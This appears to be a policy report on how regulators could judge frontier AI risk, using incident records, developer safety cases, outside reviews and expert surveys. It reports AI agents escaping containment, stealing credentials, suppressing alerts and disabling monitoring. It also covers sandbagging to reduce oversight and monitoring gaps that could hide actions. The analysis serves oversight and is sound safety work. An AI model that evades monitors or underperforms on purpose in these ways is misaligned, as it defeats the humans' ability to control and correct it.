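These objections are good reasons to require early approval only for the most capable systems. They do not justify waiting until release, because a regulator cannot prevent an escape that has already happened. It seems best to check containment before training and testing, let staff use the model in stages, and review the model most thoroughly before release. On June 27 OpenAI had a warning and chose to continue, so approval should also require the developer to stop when a serious alert remains unexplained. The regulator should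 be able to order a stop as well.

### What the record leaves out

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing practices. The state alleges that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

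The complaint also uses "loss of control" more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, since OpenAI regained control of the Hugging Face agents within days of noticing them.

Some incidents are missing from the public record because nobody noticed them. The RubyGems agents put "oai" in their package names, which helped investigators, and a more careful agent would have been harder to trace. Agents may also interfere with the systems meant to record their actions. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The most worrying behaviour could therefore be the least likely to appear in incident counts.

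Developers also control most of the facts about incidents they do disclose. The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented because the victim had its own records, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. OpenAI also let the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour. By contrast, the researchers who investigated RubyGems could see only what the agents had uploaded, so they could not tell why the agents had chosen that method. The public account of the September 20 incident comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

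Companies can have good reasons to withhold details. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that other companies should decide whether to disclose flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That is a reason to delay publication, but OpenAI could still give the details to a regulator in confidence.

The number of reported incidents is a poor way to compare developers, because a developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that does not. A regulator who penalized each reported incident would discourage developers from searching. She would do better to penalize concealment, and to compare developers only after checking how thoroughly each had searched.

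A regulator could not work out the probability of a catastrophe even from a complete count of incidents. Suppose a year has 80 incidents, none catastrophic. If each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 8%. If the chance were one in a million, it would be about 0.008%. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% a year would refuse approval in the first case and grant it in the second, but a year without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either. By the same method used for clean test runs, 80 harmless incidents rule out only chances above about 3.7% per incident.

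Near misses would be more informative if researchers knew how often the later steps towards a catastrophe follow the earlier ones. The Hugging Face agents escaped, stole credentials and spread through another company's network, but OpenAI could still shut them down. A regulator needs to know how often a more capable model would get that far and then survive a shutdown, and these incidents do not show that.

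## Developers' safety cases and risk reports under outside review

Test results and incident records do not by themselves show whether a system is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer uses them to argue that it is, with evidence for each step. The regulator can refuse approval if an essential step lacks support, without having to show that the system is dangerous. The developer must then repair the argument.

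*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed borrowing safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It said they could help with both developers' own decisions and government regulation, but that much had to happen before they could substantially influence either.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model on the company's research code for six months. The regulator accepts at most a 0.1% chance that the model will copy itself to a server outside the company's control. The developer claims the risk is below this limit and supports this with three sub-claims.

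| Sub-claim | Evidence | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try to escape | Behaviour tests and a search of past transcripts | 5% chance that it tries |
| If it tries, its isolated environment will probably hold it | Hired hackers broke out in 10 of 100 attempts | 10% chance that it gets out |
| If it gets out, staff will probably stop it before it copies itself | Staff stopped 90 of 100 staged escapes | 10% chance that they fail |

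If these figures are right, the chance of an escape is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%, which is half the limit.

The third row is the weakest because the monitoring was working during the staged escapes, whereas a model that can break out of its environment may also be able to switch the monitoring off. If staff would miss half of such escapes, the overall risk rises to 0.25%. The burden of proof is on the developer, not the regulator, so the developer has to show that half is too high, perhaps by moving the monitors to machines the model cannot reach and repeating the drills with testers who have already broken out.

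She can check the second and third rows by repeating the attacks and the drills. The 5% in the first row is a judgement about what the model would do in situations nobody has tested. If she instead assumed that the model would certainly try to escape, the other two figures would give a risk of 1%, and the developer would have to make its controls ten times as reliable to get approval.

### What would defeat each type of argument

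The example combines an argument that the model is trustworthy with an argument that it is contained. A developer could also argue that its model is unable to do serious harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described these three types of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), along with a fourth in which the developer defers to AI advisers it has reason to believe.

Inability is the simplest safety argument, because a model that cannot escape is safe in that respect regardless of its goals. A single demonstration of the missing ability defeats the argument, as does evidence that the model did badly on purpose (sandbagging). Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

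The advantage of containment is that engineers can test its controls by attacking them. But it fails if there is even one way out that nobody listed, such as the web address system that OpenAI's agent used in September, or if the alarm works but nobody stops the run.

The most useful thing a developer could establish is that its model is trustworthy, because trustworthiness would still protect people if the model were too capable to contain. The developer's argument for trustworthiness would fail if the model seriously misbehaved when it thought nobody was watching. Evidence that the model recognizes tests, or that the developer trained it on similar ones, would weaken the argument but would not show that the model is dangerous.

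As models improve, developers can no longer use the argument from inability and have to rely on the other two. The hacking results of 2026 suggest that this is already happening with the claim that models can't escape from ordinary computer systems.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026 as part of the changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It uses them alongside the reviews it carries out before a model moves to its next stage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy for meeting its legal duties, is narrower. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model will get around oversight.

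Anthropic has published more of its reasoning. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's released models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked an internal team and METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the redactions mattered.

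Anthropic issued its first full risk report in February 2026 and another in August. Its policy is to produce one every three to six months. But the policy commits the company only to "work towards" comprehensive outside review, and Anthropic can change the terms whenever it likes, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers its models as of July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. The part on loss of control concerns a model that has powerful access inside an organization and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by planting flaws in the code of later models. Anthropic breaks its argument into eight claims, which combine all three types:

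- **Unable:** The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.
- **Trustworthy:** It is very unlikely that the models have a severe tendency to misbehave across many situations that Anthropic has failed to notice.
- **Contained:** If they did have such a tendency, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

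The first of these claims supports the second. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe, widespread misconduct in its models, but this is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. If they were better at hiding misconduct than Anthropic believes, the second claim would lose much of its support, and Anthropic says the third offers only moderate protection. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

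Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change is to Anthropic's credit, since a company writing only to reassure people would not have made it. It also shows how quickly such judgements can change, since in April Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released.

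### METR's verdict on the August report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer does not want, was low as of July. The review was fairly light, and the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company later gave METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

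The researchers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, so they mostly accepted the argument from inability described above. They were much less persuaded by the other two arguments, which relied on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train the models to behave well.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. These criticisms are compatible with agreeing that the risk was low. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%, and a developer using these methods would report "low" risk for every safe model and for 80% of dangerous ones. A report of "low" risk should then reduce her estimate only to about 1.6%. Nearly all her confidence that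 the model is safe would have to come from what she already believed about its abilities.

The review appeared three months after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. METR's agreement about the July models gives little support to a claim about the newer ones, but the doubts about method apply to both.

Whether a regulator should have approved the July models on this evidence depends on how strictly she applies the burden of proof. If the developer must demonstrate safety, the report fails because it cannot confidently rule out misalignment, even though the reviewers thought its conclusion was probably true. If she needs only a best guess, the same review supports approval. But when the harm would be a thousand times as large as the benefit, a best guess that the risk is "low" is not enough unless someone can say that "low" means less than 0.1%.

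METR has made similar distinctions about another danger, that AI systems will speed up AI research until people cannot keep up. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text, so the criticism seems to have had some effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

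### What the public did not see

The internal version of the August report contained examples of misconduct or failed oversight that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The difference could greatly affect a safety case. As an illustration, if the public evidence implied that monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions and the full evidence implied 70%, the share missed would be 30% instead of 5%, and any risk calculated from it would be six times as high. A regulator reading the public version could check every step of the argument and still be misled, because the omissions favoured the developer.

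Mythos 5 found a similar problem when Anthropic gave it access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. The model described the report as mostly candid, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism and published it, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish the criticism unless it was true.

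The same article describes a problem that a reviewer could not have found by reading even the unredacted February risk report, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. For eleven months, an internal setting had turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons on platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers. The setting also turned off the logs, so the monitoring systems recorded nothing. Anthropic discovered this in April 2026, two months after the report, which had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. It found no clear malicious use among 133 million conversations, but acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

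Developers also withhold evidence that could help their competitors. This limited what METR could publish from a larger study, run from August to October, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

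Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would increase the danger by showing other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument against publication, but not against showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

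Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that it marked. A company can easily allow such a statement, which helps readers a good deal.

### Access, payment and the right to publish

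The terms of a review largely determine what it can establish, and they have varied widely within a few months. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. The two organizations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

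| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report only | Anything Anthropic did not veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Extensive internal data, interviews with staff | Its main conclusions, with most of the best evidence removed |
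| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal systems, but not customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto, subject to narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. A regulator should therefore not treat "independently reviewed" as a single standard.

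Deeper access helps reviewers find problems. METR and Redwood Research discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. At Anthropic, even preparing for a review helped: while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found its fourth case of unauthorized access, which its own search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

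METR accepts no payment for its reviews and is funded by donations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers. If reviewers differ in strictness, a developer can pick a lenient one.

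Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the industry, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. The criticism about closeness is hard to dismiss, but METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply do what the company wants. METR's lack of authority seems the more serious weakness, because Anthropic can go on using a model even if METR calls the company's argument inadequate.

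A regulator could remove some of these problems by assigning the reviewers, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and forbidding developers from ending a review early. These steps would not create more experts, and anyone who understands frontier models well enough to review them probably has friends or former colleagues at the companies that build them, or will later work for one.

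Reviewers also need to hear from employees who disagree with the official argument. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned, saying that the companies building AI were not "being nearly careful enough" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). A regulator would want to know why he thought so, even though his statement does not prove any particular report wrong. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

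### How often reviewers miss a bad argument

No one seems to have a good measure of how reliably reviewers find flaws in AI safety cases. Experience in older industries gives more reason for caution than evidence of how often review works. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

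The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that led to the fire. The people involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. QinetiQ's independence did not help, because the company shared the assumption it was supposed to question and approved the work without examining it properly.

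An AI regulator could measure how well its reviewers find flaws in safety cases. It could plant errors in practice cases and count how many the reviewers find. It could also have two teams review the same real case separately. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true figures are probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other.

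She could check much of what METR reports without its full expertise, because much of it is factual, such as whether monitoring covers a particular use of a model or whether staff responded to a staged alarm. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misconduct. Lawyers have reasons to list every risk in such a filing, but a company that misleads investors can face penalties, so the admission is stronger evidence than an ordinary public statement.

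The most important judgement in METR's October review was that the July models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and this is much harder to check. In the later study of Anthropic's research, METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A regulator who read the same material would still have to decide whose interpretation to believe.

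## Expert estimates of the danger and limits on acceptable risk

A regulator who cannot work out the probability of catastrophe from tests or incidents could ask many experts and average their estimates. Experts outside the industry have less reason than a developer to mislead her, but she cannot check their answers either. Surveys have produced averages from below 0.1% to almost 20%.

### What the surveys asked

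The most recent estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's standing panel has more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median expert's estimates are 1% and 10%.

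Another group asked about smaller disasters and got higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds, in which the specialists could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, within five years. On average, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17% if nobody took further precautions and 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic ones. These estimates don't conflict with those of the institute's panel, which was considering about 800 times as many deaths.

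The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median answer was 10%, twice the 2023 figure. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

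*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the middle 90% of answers to this question in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. In 2022, superforecasters and experts debated for months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

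| Asked | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | To 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | Standing panel |
| Late 2025 | AI risk specialists | Misaligned AI causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | Five years | Mean 17%, or 9% with precautions | 20% where known |
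| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 10% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 15% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | Median 3% | Tournament |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | Median 0.38% | Tournament |

These figures don't measure the probability of loss of control. Most also cover misuse, such as an engineered plague, and they exclude loss of control that does limited damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found no expert agreement on how likely loss of control is.

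### Why the answers differ

Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change experts' estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question about AI causing that outcome. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause it, so the narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to machines being able to automate every occupation until 2098.

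Forecasting organizations can also misreport what they asked. According to a discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an early report on its panel. The institute had asked participants what share of the panel would choose a particular scenario, but presented their answers as the probability of that scenario.

The people who reply may not be typical either. Nine in ten of those AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not respond. Of those who did, 51% gave at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the others would have given that much, to about 95%, if all of them would have. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, towards researchers who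 are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading developers, who publish less than they used to.

Self-selection might strongly affect estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% when asked almost the same question as the researchers. The organizers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, so the audience's views explain only part of the difference between the two groups' answers.

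The general public can look more or less worried than experts, depending on the question. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a September 2026 poll of six countries in which between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But the public members of the institute's panel gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. People who choose "moderate risk" from a list may not have a specific probability in mind.

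Experts also disagree about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, while others see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Superforecasters tend to start from how often comparable disasters have happened, and human extinction has never happened. People who start from a detailed account of how AI could escape control usually arrive at a higher estimate of the risk.

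Skeptics question the later steps of such scenarios. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that producing a pathogen involves many delicate steps, and one mistake can ruin the process. This is a reason to expect some uncontrolled systems to fail to cause a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about a system that could recruit human help and try repeatedly.

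Close agreement among estimates would not establish the size of the risk. Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published estimates, including expert polls. A regulator should therefore not count their answers as 241 independent opinions. Human experts who have read the same surveys are not fully independent either.

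### What a forecasting record can show

Superforecasters have a record of giving probabilities that match events, but they earned it mainly on political and economic questions that were answered within months or a few years. There is little evidence that their skill carries over to forecasts about new technology or forecasts that run to the end of the century.

The tournament's short-range questions provide a limited check on the forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, though the experts were closer. Across all the questions resolved by then, neither group was clearly more accurate.

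The absence of a catastrophe helps much less in judging which group is right. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% implies about a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2030, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 0.04%. A regulator who starts out thinking both groups equally likely to be right should raise the superforecasters' chance of being right to only 50.07% if no extinction has happened by 2030.

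Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to such estimates because scientific claims must be falsifiable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, nearly concedes this. He called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Khlaaf is right that these numbers are not measurements, but that does not make the true probability low. The regulator still has to decide whether to treat it as above or below the limit on acceptable risk.

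She could learn more from forecasts of earlier steps, such as when a model will first evade a shutdown in a realistic trial, because she can check them in time to affect her decisions. A forecaster who has repeatedly been right about the earlier steps deserves more weight on the later ones, though how much more is a matter of judgement.

### When the estimates lead to opposite decisions

The table applies the one-shot rule to five estimates, assuming for now that the regulator is deciding whether AI as a whole should go ahead. Two are individual estimates listed in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so the comparison is rough.

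| Estimate | Harm 10 times the benefit | Harm 100 times | Harm 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher: below 0.01% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| AI researchers, 2024: 10% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher: 70% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

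A regulator's choice of average can also reverse her decision. If the benefit counts as 1 and the harm as 10, the limit on acceptable risk is 9.1%. Approval then has an expected value of +0.45 at the 2023 survey's median of 5%, but −0.78 at its mean of 16.2%. A regulator who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because the expected value falls in proportion to the probability. This gives a minority with very high estimates a large influence. If she thinks those people are mistaken, she can give them less weight, but she should explain why instead of switching to the median.

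Finding the best experts and ignoring the rest would remove only some of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### From all of AI to one model

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also says "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The two statements are consistent because most of the danger could come from models that do not exist yet.

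If ten generations of models were each twice as dangerous as the one before, and their risks added up to 10%, the first would carry a risk of about 0.01% and the tenth about 5%. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% per model should approve the first four and refuse the rest. But she would refuse all ten if she assigned each model either the full 10% or an equal share of 1%.

What she needs is the difference her decision makes:

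added risk = (chance of catastrophe if she approves) − (chance of catastrophe if she refuses).

If the chance of catastrophe is 5.02% with approval and 5% without it, approval adds 0.02 percentage points, even though the danger is considerable either way. Approval could instead lower the chance if refusal would let a less careful rival take the lead. It could also raise the chance by much more than the model's own risk of escaping, for instance if the model would help its developer build more dangerous successors.

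None of the surveys above includes estimates of this difference. Respondents' answers also depend on what they expect regulators to do. Some of the institute's forecasters thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity. Their low estimates assume that governments will act, so a regulator who took those estimates as a reason to do nothing would undermine that assumption.

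Developers use the idea of added risk, which they usually call marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they measure it against inconsistent baselines. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), puts a model in its critical category only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the listed threats. Comparing a model with those already available makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal who already has one capable model gains little from a second. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because every system that might escape adds a separate chance of an escape, however many similar systems already exist.

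Small risks also accumulate. Fifty approvals that each add an independent risk of 0.1% produce a total risk of about 4.9%. To keep the total below 1%, the regulator would have to hold the average to about 0.02% per approval. She therefore needs a limit on the risk from all approvals combined, as well as on the risk from each model.

### Limits on probability and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which a system may not proceed. The regulator could express it as a probability, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Developers mostly use capability limits instead. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all name capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, while governments have used the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute.

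The main advantage of a capability limit is that people can test whether a model has crossed it. A regulator can check whether a model breaks into a hardened network but cannot observe a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. But crossing a capability limit does not usually stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Whether the release was acceptable depends on how well the safeguards work, which tests of hacking ability do not measure.

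A capability limit also contains a hidden judgement about acceptable risk, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes. Suppose experts estimate the following risks for models with the same safeguards:

| What the model can do | Estimated risk of catastrophe | Estimate with a tenfold safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot break into a weakly defended network | 0.005% | 0.05% |
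| Can break into a weakly defended network | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Can break into a hardened network | 0.5% | 5% |

With a probability limit of 0.1%, the regulator should refuse only models that can break into hardened networks. The same proposal recommends a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. If she multiplies the estimates by ten to provide that margin, she should also refuse models that can break into weakly defended networks. If a developer announces only a capability threshold, without the limit and margin behind it, outsiders cannot tell how much risk it has decided to accept.

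### The case for and against a number

Supporters of numerical limits can point to older industries. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. With a published limit, people can compare AI with other dangers, and a regulator has a harder time relaxing the standard for an attractive system. A developer that calls its risk "low" would also have to give a figure.

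One objection is that nobody can show whether a system meets the limit. A developer that calculates a risk of 0.2% can lower it to 0.05% by halving two doubtful assumptions, and each change might be defensible. The result would still be a guess, though it would look like a measurement, and a regulator who accepted it would be relying on a claim it could not verify. An honest developer that reported 0.2% would lose out to one that made more favorable assumptions.

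These objections are much stronger against basing approval solely on the applicant's own estimate than against using a number to design the rules. The regulator could publish a limit of 0.1%, work out which capabilities and safeguards seem consistent with it, and test for those. Critics who thought a test too lenient could then challenge a particular assumption behind it. The Singapore Consensus suggests estimating how often each method of controlling AI would succeed, which would provide useful evidence about such assumptions. If a system's risk could plausibly lie on either side of the limit, the burden of proof implies that the regulator should refuse approval or allow only a smaller, reversible trial.

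### Who should set the limit

Specialists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but that does not qualify them to decide how much risk other people should bear. AI researchers themselves disagree about which policy their estimates support. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it continued at the current pace.

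Letting developers set the limit on acceptable risk is harder to defend. The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing those risks. A company that sets its own limit decides how much danger other people will face for its profit. The company may still be the first to see that a limit is too loose, so a regulator should ask its advice.

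*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes that companies, governments and other affected groups work out the thresholds together. Opinion polls are a poor substitute for this deliberation. In the six-country poll, 45% to 51% of respondents favoured a pause in developing more powerful AI, and 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. But the pollsters didn't ask respondents to choose between a 0.1% and a 1% risk, or tell them what they would have to give up for each.

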